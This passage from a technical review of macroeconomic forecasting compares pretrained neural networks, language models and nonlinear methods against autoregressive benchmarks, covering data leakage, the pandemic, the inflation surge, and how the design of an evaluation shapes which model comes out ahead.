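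In the first of two stages, Carriero and colleagues trained the network on about ten million simulated series and no real data, so this stage could not have exposed it to any actual outcomes. Some series have trends and seasonal patterns, while others have steps, spikes or a mean that switches between two levels. One group is generated by the continuous-time equivalent of an AR(1) whose coefficients change between regimes. This stage took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

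In the second stage, they adapted the network to macroeconomic data, starting again for each monthly vintage. They estimated several standard models on the data published by that month and used the fitted models to simulate panels of about 126 series over 400 months.

| Source of the artificial panels | Number per vintage | What the panels reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of actual data, two to eight years long, joined in random order | 900 | Any pattern that fits within a block |
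| Bayesian vector autoregressions | 500 | How some series lead others |
| A separate AR(2) for each series | 400 | The persistence of each series |
| Factor models with up to three factors | 300 | Movements that many series share |

At each training step, the network receives 240 months of at least 32 series from one of these panels, with a little noise added, and predicts the final part. The 6,000 steps take nine minutes. A full update for a new vintage, including estimating the models and simulating the panels, takes less than 45 minutes. Carriero and colleagues have released the network's coefficients for each vintage.

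The simulated series still involve a little hindsight, because researchers designed them in the 2020s, and the events of 2008 and 2020 may have influenced the decision to include sudden shifts and changes of regime. This hindsight is far weaker than what a model gains from training on the outcomes themselves.

### Small gains on most series

The table gives the median relative error across the 123 US series in the test described at the start, which uses data as published from August 1999 to December 2024 and an AR(1) as the benchmark. "Current month" means the month in which the forecaster makes the forecast, before that month's figures are out.

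| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon. Its share was 86% at one month and about 75% at twelve, while the Bayesian vector autoregression's share fell from 53% to 17%. MACROCAST was also rarely much worse than the AR(1). One month ahead, its error was more than 10% higher for only about 1% of series. At twelve months, the vector autoregression and the factor model had errors that much higher than the AR(1)'s for about a quarter of series.

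However, the typical gain was only 2.9% at one month and 0.5% at twelve, a gain few forecasters would notice. The 80% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks because the series overlap. Ten measure housing starts and permits, and more than a dozen count employees in various industries, so a model that does well in one housing or hiring slump wins many comparisons at once.

The median also conceals large differences between series. The next table shows four of the best-known ones.

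| Series and horizon | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Bayesian vector autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment, 1 month | 0.747 | 0.849 | 0.855 |
| Payroll employment, 12 months | 0.900 | 0.963 | 1.042 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.987 | 1.011 | 0.962 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.002 | 1.017 | 1.040 |
| Unemployment, 1 month | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Unemployment, 12 months | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.046 |
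| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 0.863 | 0.874 | 1.557 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 0.989 | 1.009 | 1.126 |

The 25% gain for payrolls is large for this literature, and some of it lasts for a year. For industrial production, the gain was about 1% at one month and had disappeared by twelve. The linear vector autoregression beat MACROCAST one month ahead for industrial production and, by a much wider margin, for unemployment. No model reliably beat the AR(1) for share prices.

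### Size, leakage and further training

Carriero and colleagues used Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 as released, so both may have benefited from leakage. MACROCAST still matched Chronos-2 overall, with less than a hundredth as many coefficients. Either leakage helped Chronos-2 little on most series, or Chronos-2 is worse at forecasting than its results suggest.

Housing is the exception. Chronos-2's median relative error for housing series was 0.884 at one month and 0.762 at twelve, and Moirai 2's results were similar. MACROCAST's errors were higher, at 0.959 and 0.921. The larger models might have learned about the 2006–2009 housing bust from their training data, or they might be better at following long swings of this kind. The test cannot separate these explanations because the models differ in both size and training data.

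Pretrained models have improved quickly. In their earlier study on data up to 2023, Carriero and colleagues found that only two of five pretrained models, Moirai and Google's TimesFM, could compete with an autoregression. Those two did no better than vector autoregressions and factor models, and they sometimes produced unreasonable forecasts.

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) report in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* that Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT, using only past growth, could match or beat standard models of New Zealand's GDP growth, including ones from the central bank. The three models' accuracy fell during sudden shocks but recovered faster than that of the older methods.

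Results conflict on whether it helps to train such a model further on macroeconomic data. According to Carriero and colleagues, a 2026 working paper by Pablo Guerron-Quintana and co-authors found that Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average for US data, but that further training on a short macroeconomic sample made it worse for most variables and horizons. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the network adapted to one sample and lost some of the general patterns it had learned. *Chronos-2* (2025), Amazon's own account of the model, discloses that Guerron-Quintana also works for the company. That is a reason for some caution about the result in the model's favor, but hardly about the finding that further training made it worse.

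### BISTRO and its test years

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had better results from further training. Its model, BISTRO, starts from Moirai, whose training data were only about 0.1% economic and financial. Koyuncu and colleagues trained Moirai further on 4,925 BIS series from 63 economies. Training the same network on the BIS data alone gave weaker forecasts. Both findings fit the second explanation, since even several thousand macroeconomic series were too few to train a network of this size from scratch. The BIS collection is far larger than one country's history, which may be why further training helped here but harmed Chronos-2. MACROCAST makes up for the same shortage of data by simulating its panels.

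The table gives average errors across countries relative to an AR(1). Horizons are in months for inflation and unemployment and in quarters for GDP.

| Variable and model | 1 month or quarter | 3 months or 2 quarters | 6 months or 3 quarters | 12 months or 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, BISTRO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Inflation, Moirai | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment, BISTRO | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
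| Unemployment, Moirai | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| GDP growth, BISTRO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| GDP growth, Moirai | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |

Koyuncu and colleagues call these figures medians, but the figures match the averages of the paper's country results, and a few very inaccurate forecasts raise those averages. BISTRO's error for inflation a year ahead was 3.87 times the AR(1)'s for Sweden and 0.94 times the AR(1)'s for the median country.

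BISTRO clearly improves on Moirai, but its gains over the AR(1) are harder to interpret. The GDP target is growth over four quarters, three of which are already known when forecasting one quarter ahead. An AR(1) in four-quarter growth uses only the latest four-quarter rate, so it cannot separate those three quarters from the one that drops out. Even if quarterly growth were completely unpredictable, adding up the known quarters would give an error 24% smaller than the AR(1)'s. BISTRO's average gain at that horizon was 21%.

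The test also allows both forms of leakage. Koyuncu and colleagues forecast 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023, and trained the model on the other years from 1984 to 2024. The model had therefore trained on the financial crisis and the pandemic before it forecast 1995. Koyuncu and colleagues also ignore data revisions, arguing that few series other than GDP are revised much.

Koyuncu and colleagues' best-known example is the US inflation surge. Using data up to June 2021, the AR(1) and Moirai predicted that inflation would soon fall, while BISTRO predicted that it would last. But BISTRO's training data included 2021. Koyuncu and colleagues reply that the training series had no labels and showed monthly rather than annual inflation, and that a network that had memorised the surge would have reproduced it exactly. This rules out only perfect recall, because a network trained on dozens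 of countries where inflation rose and stayed high in 2021 and 2022 will tend to predict that rising inflation persists, even if it cannot reproduce a single figure.

### Asking a language model

A language model such as ChatGPT is trained mainly on text, and a forecaster can ask it for a number. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024) asked Google's PaLM to forecast US inflation from 2019 to 2023. Its forecasts had a lower mean squared error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons, and they returned to 2% more slowly. The slower return was correct for those years, but PaLM's training data probably included text about them, and Faria e Castro and Leibovici call the forecasts "in-sample".

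A researcher can tell a language model to ignore everything after a certain date, but has no way to check that it does. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) therefore collected forecasts in real time for *ChatMacro*. From May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve. They later asked the same question as if it were various dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model to use only information available at the time. OpenAI announced the model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, though another OpenAI page gives December 2023.

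The table compares its estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which publishes a daily estimate from a statistical model.

| Month forecast | Outcome in the training data? | ChatGPT's error relative to the Cleveland Fed's | Wrong direction, ChatGPT | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to April 2023, backdated | Probably | 1.5 | 24% | 18% |
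| May 2023 to April 2024, backdated | Probably not | 3.6 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 to June 2025, live | No | 2.7 | 54% | 15% |

ChatGPT's forecasts were far less accurate, relative to the Cleveland Fed's, once the outcomes could not have been in its training data. Its longer-horizon forecasts also stopped responding to events and hardly changed from month to month.

There is also more direct evidence of recall. When Alam and colleagues asked for a forecast as of May 2021 for inflation in May 2022, 17.5% of the answers were 8.6%, close to the actual 8.53%, even though inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. Similarly, *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, published by the Bank of England, finds that more recently released GPT models report higher perceived inflation, as would happen if their training data included more text about the surge.

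The drop in accuracy does not prove that language models cannot forecast, because GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and the question it was given did not include the latest inflation figures. Its live estimates therefore relied on knowledge that was at least several months old. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results, the forecasts moved more but were not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026. The study does establish that backdated forecasts cannot settle whether a language model can forecast, whichever model is tested. Neither study used an autoregression as the benchmark, so neither provides direct evidence on whether a language model can beat one.

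### What this implies about the autoregression

MACROCAST provides the best evidence on why autoregressions do well, because pretraining removes much of the difficulty of estimating a rich model. If short samples were the main obstacle, its gains should have been large. They were widespread but mostly small, which fits the first explanation better. For a series where the AR(1) explains 25% of the variance, the network explains about 29% if its relative error is 0.971 and about 26% if it is 0.995. Chronos-2 is more than a hundred times larger and did no better overall, so the small gains are probably not due to a lack of capacity.

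With 400 months of data, estimating an AR(1)'s two coefficients adds only about 0.25% to its typical error. A network that just estimated the same equation more precisely could gain no more than that, so MACROCAST must be using patterns that the AR(1) leaves out. The vector autoregression and the factor model estimate such patterns from the sample alone, and their median errors were higher than the AR(1)'s beyond one month, so short samples still seem to matter somewhat.

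These patterns may be largely linear. Of the 2,100 artificial panels for each vintage, 1,200 come from linear models, including 400 from simulated autoregressions. Suppose a series' history is equally likely to have come from an autoregression, which implies a forecast of 3, or a factor model, which implies 2. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 2.5, or 2.75 if the autoregression is three times as likely. A network trained on a mixture of models therefore learns to average their forecasts, giving more weight to the models that fit the history better. Pooled forecasts made without a neural network also beat every individual method in Stock and Watson's large comparison.

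On this reading, MACROCAST is partly an efficient way to combine autoregressions with their linear rivals. Carriero and colleagues think it also captures nonlinear behaviour in periods of turmoil. That is possible, because the 900 panels made from actual data keep any nonlinear patterns in those data. Comparing MACROCAST with a plain average of the autoregression, the vector autoregression and the factor model would help settle this, but their test did not include such an average.

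The third explanation may also account for some of the gain. MACROCAST bases its forecasts on at most about ten years of data, whereas the AR(1) uses a sample that keeps growing. After a location shift, this gives the network the advantage of a rolling window. An autoregression estimated on the same ten years would show how much this matters.

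## Whether nonlinear models pay off in recessions and inflation surges

Most of the comparisons so far average over many years, which can hide a trade-off. The autoregression might forecast best in ordinary times, while richer models do better in recessions and inflation surges, when bad forecasts do the most harm. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* gives this idea some support, because it found that nonlinearity helped more when economic uncertainty and financial stress were high.

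Squared errors already give recessions and inflation surges a lot of weight. Suppose a tenth of all quarters are recessions, and the autoregression's typical error is 3 in those quarters and 1 in the others. Its mean squared error is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and half of that comes from recessions. A rival model with errors 20% smaller in recessions could have errors almost 17% larger in all other quarters and still match the autoregression overall. If richer models routinely gained this much in recessions, they should have beaten the autoregression in more of the long comparisons than they did.

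### US output in expansions and recessions

*Forecasting Output* (Chauvet and Potter, 2013) compared real-time forecasts of US output growth separately for expansions and recessions. Simple autoregressions, both linear and nonlinear, were the most accurate in expansions, though a DSGE model and a vector autoregression with financial variables also did relatively well. Output growth was much harder to forecast in recessions, and most models did poorly. The most accurate model in recessions was an autoregression that also used a regime-switching factor model.

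In a model of this kind, the common factor behind several indicators switches between expansion and recession. Suppose output grows by 3% a year in expansions and shrinks by 2% in recessions. If the indicators imply a 5% chance of recession, the forecast is 2.75%. If they fall together and the chance rises to 80%, the forecast drops to −1%. Clements and Krolzig found that regime switching barely improved forecasts when the model used only output data. The factor model can do better because the regime can be identified sooner from several series than from output alone.

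Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra series rather than the switching. *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates* supports this. With simple forecasting techniques, it improved on an AR(2) by using data on either consumer spending or the sum of consumer spending, fixed investment and government purchases. The gains were especially visible in recessions and modest in expansions. The AR(2) was again hard to beat four quarters ahead.

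Chauvet and Potter recommend separate models for normal times and for abrupt changes, but it is hard to know when to switch. In the example above, suppose the forecaster also has a recession model with a mean squared error of 1.5 in expansions and 5 in recessions. Using it in every quarter gives an overall mean squared error of 1.85, slightly worse than the autoregression's 1.8. Always picking the right model would lower it to 1.4, which makes the typical error 12% smaller than the autoregression's. Now suppose the forecaster relies on a warning signal that catches half of the recession quarters and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the others. The mean squared error is then about 1.65, and the typical error is only 4% smaller than the autoregression's.

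Judging forecasts only in recessions also favours pessimists. Suppose growth varies randomly around 2%. Whenever output shrinks, a forecaster who always predicts zero will beat one who always predicts 2%, although neither knows anything about the future. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. This objection applies only partly to the factor model, because it captured the timing and depth of recessions better than the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters, whose accuracy was otherwise comparable.

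### British forecasts in the pandemic

In 2020 many series moved far outside their historical range. Plain forests and boosted trees cannot predict values outside that range because they average past outcomes, but forests that fit a linear equation in each group of observations can. Marcellino, Stevanovic and Goulet Coulombe (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, tested how much this matters. They used 112 monthly UK series starting in 1998, plus 19 US series, to forecast twelve UK variables one to three months ahead from 2008 to late 2020.

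The table gives one-month-ahead forecast errors relative to those of an autoregression with lags chosen by the BIC. The autoregressive forest fits an AR(2) in each group, and the no-growth forecast leaves the variable at its latest level.

| Variable | Plain forest, 2011–19 | Plain forest, 2008–20 | Autoregressive forest, 2011–19 | Autoregressive forest, 2008–20 | No growth, 2011–19 | No growth, 2008–20 |
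|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Hours worked | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Industrial production | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Retail sales | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.84 |

Both forests performed within 5% of the autoregression in the calm years. Over the longer period, which includes two recessions, they were sometimes much better and sometimes much worse. For hours worked, forests with a linear part were the only methods that beat the autoregression one month ahead. Marcellino and colleagues attribute this to the forests' faster response to the first shock. But the same autoregressive forest did much worse than the autoregression for industrial production and retail sales, where predicting no growth beat both. This is probably because these series fell sharply and then rebounded, so a method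 that projected the fall forward missed the rebound.

The study reports similar gains for hours in the pandemic months alone, but its table of labour market and activity results for those months is identical to the table for the whole period from 2011. The figures for 2008 to 2020 are therefore safer to use.

Marcellino and colleagues also class kernel ridge regression among the methods that can predict unprecedented values. But no past month was similar to April 2020, so all the weights would have been close to zero, and so would the forecast. Consistent with this, the method's errors for hours, industrial production and retail sales were within a percentage point of those of the no-growth forecast.

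Relying on a single past recession can also produce bad forecasts, as it did for housing costs in the retail price index. The only earlier recession in the data was that of 2008–09, when housing costs collapsed along with output, so most models with many predictors forecast another collapse in 2020 that did not happen. One month ahead, only the two forests built on small autoregressions beat the ordinary autoregression, and two and three months ahead no model did. The forest that had forecast hours best, which used four factors in its linear part, had an error for housing costs 6.7 times the autoregression's.

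One of the largest gains in the study came in calm years. For housing costs from 2011 to 2019, a forest built on an AR(6) had a one-month-ahead error about 45% lower than the autoregression's. The forest's estimates imply that the average growth of these costs changed permanently after 2008, and it relied heavily on the date and interest rates to group observations. The gain seems to reflect adaptation to a location shift more than an advantage in crises.

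### What 2020 does to an estimated autoregression

Extreme observations can also damage the autoregression itself. Least squares estimates the coefficient of an AR(1) with a mean of zero by dividing the sum of the products of consecutive values by the sum of the squared earlier values. With a variance of 1, a true coefficient of 0.5 and 400 months of data, that is about 200/400. Now add three months with values of −70, 14 and 0. The products fall by 980 and the squares rise by 5,096, so the estimate becomes

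(200 − 980) / (400 + 5,096) ≈ −0.14

After a good month the equation now predicts a slightly bad one, because of three months out of 403.

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, propose a remedy for vector autoregressions that works equally well for a single series. They multiply the usual shock by a factor s:

yₜ = a + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

The factor s is 1 until February 2020, takes a separately estimated value in each of March, April and May, and then falls gradually back towards 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by s gives an ordinary regression in which each month has a weight of 1/s². In their monthly US data, the estimates for the three months were about 17, 70 and 20, so April 2020 had about one five-thousandth of the weight of a normal month. In the example, factors of 70, 20 and 16 for the three extreme months bring the estimated coefficient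 back to 0.48.

*How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) found that, without any adjustment for the extreme months of the pandemic, the model implied that the effects of a shock to unemployment would explode. With the adjustment, the estimates were very similar to those from data ending in February 2020. Dropping the extreme months is therefore acceptable for estimating coefficients, but it makes the forecast look too certain, because the model then assumes that shocks have already returned to their normal size. The working paper says that dropping them "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the published article says only that it may do so.

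*Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) instead gives each month from March to August 2020 its own constant. This lets the size of the disturbance differ between variables, whereas the common factor s scales all shocks by the same proportion. Although those six months are only about 1% of the sample, adjusting for them changed the forecasts noticeably. In March 2022 the unadjusted model predicted that US unemployment would start rising almost immediately, while the adjusted one predicted about eight months of decline first. Unemployment edged down over the rest of that year.

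Another option is to keep using coefficients estimated on data up to 2019, but *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) points out that this becomes harder to justify as new data arrive. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) argues for a model that handles the extreme months automatically, and uses regression trees to do this. A tree can put April 2020 in its own group, where it affects only forecasts for similar months. Trees may therefore beat an unadjusted autoregression after 2020 simply because outliers distort them less, even if the economy's normal behaviour is linear.

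### The inflation surge

Three recent studies examine whether anything forecast inflation better than simple methods when it rose after the pandemic.

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, despite large errors in recent years, were significantly more accurate than common time series benchmarks and about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Simple methods were therefore beatable, but the comparison does not test nonlinearity, because the Bank combines many models with a good deal of judgement and its staff can use information that no equation includes, such as an announced change in energy bills. Nason and Palasciano's linear network model was also more accurate than the Bank's forecasts four to six months ahead.

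Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*. They use the roughly 90,000 individual prices that British statisticians collect each month. For each of 11 spending categories, they calculate the share of prices that did not change, and the average and spread of the changes in those that did. Twelve months of these figures give 1,452 predictors. They then forecast monthly inflation up to 24 months ahead using boosted trees, re-estimated on the latest ten years of data. The benchmark is a seasonal autoregressive model with moving-average terms, and they choose its form again for each forecast using only past data.

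From 2015 to 2019 the benchmark was more accurate at all 24 horizons. From 2020 to 2024 the microdata forecast was more accurate at 23 of them, and its average absolute error was up to about 40% smaller at long horizons. Neither method's twelve-month forecasts predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. The microdata forecast did better because it predicted a gradual decline in 2023 and 2024, while the benchmark predicted that inflation would stay high.

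One possible theoretical explanation for this pattern is that firms' nonlinear pricing shows up more clearly in aggregate data after a large shock, so the distribution of price changes might then help with forecasting. But the share of unchanged prices, which should reflect this effect most directly, contributed almost nothing to the gains. The gains came from the size of typical and extreme price changes, and from seasonal patterns.

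The advantage may also come less from microdata than the comparison suggests. When the same algorithm used 36 macroeconomic series instead of individual prices, it also lost to the benchmark at every horizon before 2020 and beat it at 19 of 24 afterwards. Both versions predict averages of outcomes from the previous ten years, most of which had low inflation, so they would tend to forecast a return to lower inflation regardless of the predictors. Comparing them with a plain ten-year average would help separate this effect from forecasting skill.

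In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) studied the same surge in US data and found a different pattern. The model uses neural networks to convert 122 economic indicators into changes in trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation. One version of the trend is designed to predict inflation over the next year. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.0% over the following year, while the model's trend was almost 4%. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%, so the model's error was nearly two-fifths smaller than the professionals'. The professionals predicted the later fall in inflation better. The model had learned from 2021 that a tight labour market preceded rising inflation, and this link weakened in 2022.

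Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and of the standard model that splits inflation into a trend and temporary noise, but only about as accurate as those of an autoregression. The early warning was also less unusual than it seems, because an AR(4) in Stevanović's test already predicted about 3.5% for 2021. The network had clearer advantages in estimating the range of likely outcomes for the next year and in showing which indicators moved the trend.

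### Switching without knowing what comes next

Chen and colleagues also tested a way to use several models without predicting which state is coming. They average the benchmark, macroeconomic and microdata forecasts, and adjust the weights as errors become known:

new weight ∝ (0.98 × old weight + 0.02/3) × exp(−0.5 × absolute error)

If the three methods start with equal weights and miss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, their new weights are 38%, 34% and 28%. The small constant keeps every weight above zero, so a method that did badly for years can regain weight when conditions change.

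Before 2020 the combination was about as accurate as the benchmark, with an average gap of 1.2%. After 2020 it was more accurate at every horizon, by 16% on average. This is better evidence for richer models than their separate results, because a forecaster could have followed the rule without knowing that a surge was coming. But most of the gain did not depend on microdata. Adding the microdata forecast to a combination of the other two reduced the error by only 2.9% on average after 2020, and did not help before then.

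The rule also adjusts the weights late, because a forecaster learns the error of a twelve-month forecast only a year after making the forecast. For six-month forecasts, the average weight on microdata roughly doubled after 2020, from 21% to 41%. For twelve-month forecasts it rose only from 32% to 36%, and at the longest horizons, where the microdata forecast had its largest advantage, it fell slightly.

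All the evidence from the surge concerns one worldwide episode. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the model over 36 months, which contain only three non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts. Chen and colleagues find that the gain from adding microdata after 2020 is highly significant (a p-value of 0.001), but this is a test of whether luck could explain the results within those five years, not whether the next surge will resemble the last one.

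Researchers also designed these methods after seeing the outcomes. Chen and colleagues select settings using only past data, but it was in the 2020s that they chose how to summarize individual prices. They report four alternatives, such as excluding sale prices, and each made the separate microdata forecast 3 to 9 percentage points less accurate after 2020. They may have chosen well, or knowing the outcomes may have influenced their choice. The combined forecast depended much less on this choice, losing at most 2.8 percentage points.

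Estimates of Montes-Galdón's forward-looking trend change when later data are included, even if the method stays the same. Estimated with data up to 2025, the trend peaks in March 2021, more than a year before inflation did. When estimated in real time, however, it came down only as monthly inflation fell.

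## How the design of a comparison can decide the winner

Researchers can change which model wins a comparison without changing any of the models. A different benchmark, data set, test period or measure of error can be enough, and researchers usually choose these after seeing most of the outcomes.

### Wins over a weak autoregression

In 2004 Andrew Ang, Monika Piazzesi and Min Wei concluded that the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates was very useful for forecasting US GDP growth from 1990 to 2001. Their benchmark was an AR(1). Marcellino tested other autoregressions over the same years. The table gives each one's mean squared error relative to the AR(1)'s.

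| Autoregression with four lags | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Growth rates, with a linear trend | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Level of GDP, with a linear trend | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The equation in the last row assumes that the logarithm of GDP returns to a straight-line trend. In forecasts three years ahead, its mean squared error was 46% below the AR(1)'s, so its typical error was 27% smaller. It also beat all the interest rate models in the original study, which shows that the case for interest rates had depended on the choice of benchmark.

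The extra lags contributed nothing at that horizon. The gain came from the trend, and only in an equation for the level of GDP. Such an equation predicts fast growth after a recession, which suited a decade that began with a recession and ended with a boom. It would have done badly after 2008, when US GDP did not return to its earlier trend. Marcellino also favoured this equation because it was the best linear model over 1980 to 2004, a period that includes the test years. The test is also small, since twelve years contain only four separate three-year periods. The result is good evidence that an AR(1) can be a poor benchmark, but weaker evidence that the trend equation is a good one.

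Some of the 2026 results may have the same problem. Carriero and colleagues compare MACROCAST with an AR(1) for all 123 monthly series, and one lag is too few for many of them. In the earlier comparison of direct and iterated forecasts, going from 4 lags to 12 cut the typical error six months ahead by about a tenth for prices, wages and money. MACROCAST's median gain over the AR(1) at that horizon was less than 1%. The AR(4) in Goulet Coulombe's test of LGB+ is a more demanding benchmark, since four quarterly lags cover a full year.

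*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) used a better specified linear model and got a different result. It gave each method 101 US monthly series up to December 2024 and compared forecasts for the next 18 months. The linear model, AutoARIMA, chooses the differencing, lags and moving-average terms separately for each series. From November 2025 on, it had the lowest average error, at 0.722, where each series' error is divided by that of a naive forecast on past data. Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive methods. But all the forecasts start from the same month, so one unusual period could have decided the ranking. TimesFM-3 also extended a recent movement too far in a few series, which raised its average error.

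### Revised data and first releases

Marcellino's strongest result against linear models was for inflation, where an autoregression with drifting coefficients did best. When he repeated the comparison for 1994 to 2004 with the data available at the time, he concluded that linear models were systematically the best. The table gives the drifting-coefficient model's mean squared error relative to that of a four-lag autoregression in levels.

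| Data and test period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised data, 1980–2004 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Revised data, 1994–2004 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.92 |
| Data as published, 1994–2004 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.34 |

Real-time data alone do not explain the change from a 43% advantage at twelve months in the first row to a 34% disadvantage in the last. The middle row shows that the advantage disappears in the later years even with revised data, and Marcellino says that the period seems to matter more than the vintage. The estimation samples also differ, since the middle row uses only data from 1984 on and the last uses a moving 15-year window.

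"Systematically" is also slightly too strong, because a drifting model with lags chosen by the AIC had a real-time ratio of 0.93 one month ahead, lower than any linear model's. For GDP growth, the conclusion holds at every horizon. The trend equation's mean squared error was 0.77 times the benchmark's one quarter ahead and 0.45 times four quarters ahead, and no nonlinear model's was nearly as low.

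Early data could still put flexible models at a disadvantage. Marcellino reports two possible reasons suggested by Graham Elliott: revised series are more persistent than first releases, and information criteria select a wider variety of models on real-time data. Researchers also have to choose which release to treat as the outcome. Marcellino uses the first, while Carriero and colleagues use the figure available about six months later. GDP revisions average more than a percentage point at an annual rate, so this choice could change the ranking of models that are close in accuracy.

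### Leaving out 2020

Suppose a benchmark misses by 1 point in 49 quarters and by 10 in the second quarter of 2020. A rival misses by 0.8 in the 49 quarters and by 11 in the 2020 quarter. The rival's root mean squared error is 0.80 times the benchmark's if the 2020 quarter is excluded and 1.01 times if it is included, so including that one quarter makes the benchmark the winner.

Most researchers therefore leave out some of the pandemic, but they differ on which part. Carriero and colleagues drop forecasts for January to June 2020. Goulet Coulombe drops all of 2020, and also 2021 for GDP, unemployment and industrial production. These exclusions are reasonable, since one quarter would otherwise determine which model wins, but the results then apply only to periods without such a quarter.

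Less extreme years can also reverse a ranking. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reports year-ahead forecasts of US GDP growth for 2007 to 2019. A neural network and BART (a method that adds up many small regression trees) both had a relative error of 0.88. Adding 2021 and 2022, but not 2020, lowered BART's relative error to 0.81 and raised the network's to 1.46.

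The Survey of Professional Forecasters had a similar reversal for inflation. One quarter ahead, it was the most accurate of eleven rivals to the autoregression from 2007 to 2019, with a relative error of 0.86. From 2021 to early 2025 it was the least accurate, at 1.59, partly because the autoregression had improved. The autoregression was estimated on data going back to the 1960s, including the high inflation of the 1970s, so it predicted that high inflation would last.

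Combining calm and turbulent years can hide a change in which model forecasts better. Marcellino compared his drifting autoregression with Stock and Watson's benchmark Phillips curve for inflation a year ahead. The autoregression's mean squared error was 4.7 times the Phillips curve's in 1970–83 and 0.71 times in 1984–96. Because errors were much larger in the first period, the ratio for both periods combined would be about 4.3, even though the autoregression was more accurate in the later one.

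### When the benchmark collapses

A model's relative error also falls when the benchmark gets worse. Suppose an autoregression misses by 1 in twelve quarters and by 5 in a thirteenth, while a rival misses by 1 every time. The rival's relative root mean squared error is 0.59, even though it beats the autoregression in only one quarter.

In the LGB+ test, for GDP growth a year ahead, the errors of eight rivals relative to the AR(4)'s ranged from 0.92 to 1.14 before the pandemic. From 2022 to early 2025 they ranged from 0.53 to 0.88, so all eight beat the AR(4), most by a wide margin. But the AR(4)'s forecast for the first quarter of 2022 uses growth from the second quarter of 2020 to the first quarter of 2021, which includes both the collapse and the rebound. So 2020 still distorts later forecasts, even though the test excludes it as an outcome.

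Two other results in the risk-return paper support this explanation. A factor model that includes the same four lags did no better than the AR(4), with a relative error of 1.03. Every rival's gain also shrinks or disappears when forecasts are scored by absolute error, which gives less weight to a few large misses. The relative error of kernel ridge regression, the similarity-based method described earlier, rises from 0.67 to 0.98, and that of a random forest rises from 0.65 to 0.94. LGB+ keeps more of its gain, rising from 0.61 to 0.80. Goulet Coulombe warns of this effect for unemployment and industrial production, although GDP is the clearer case.

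### Testing nested models

An equation with four lags and 20 other predictors becomes an AR(4) if the 20 extra coefficients are zero, so econometricians call the two models nested. If the extra predictors are useless, the larger model will forecast worse, because estimating 20 more coefficients from 200 observations adds about 10% of the noise variance to its mean squared error. Equal forecast accuracy is therefore evidence that the extra predictors contain useful information.

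Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. They add the squared difference between the two forecasts to the larger model's gain in each period:

adjusted gain = e₁² − e₂² + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

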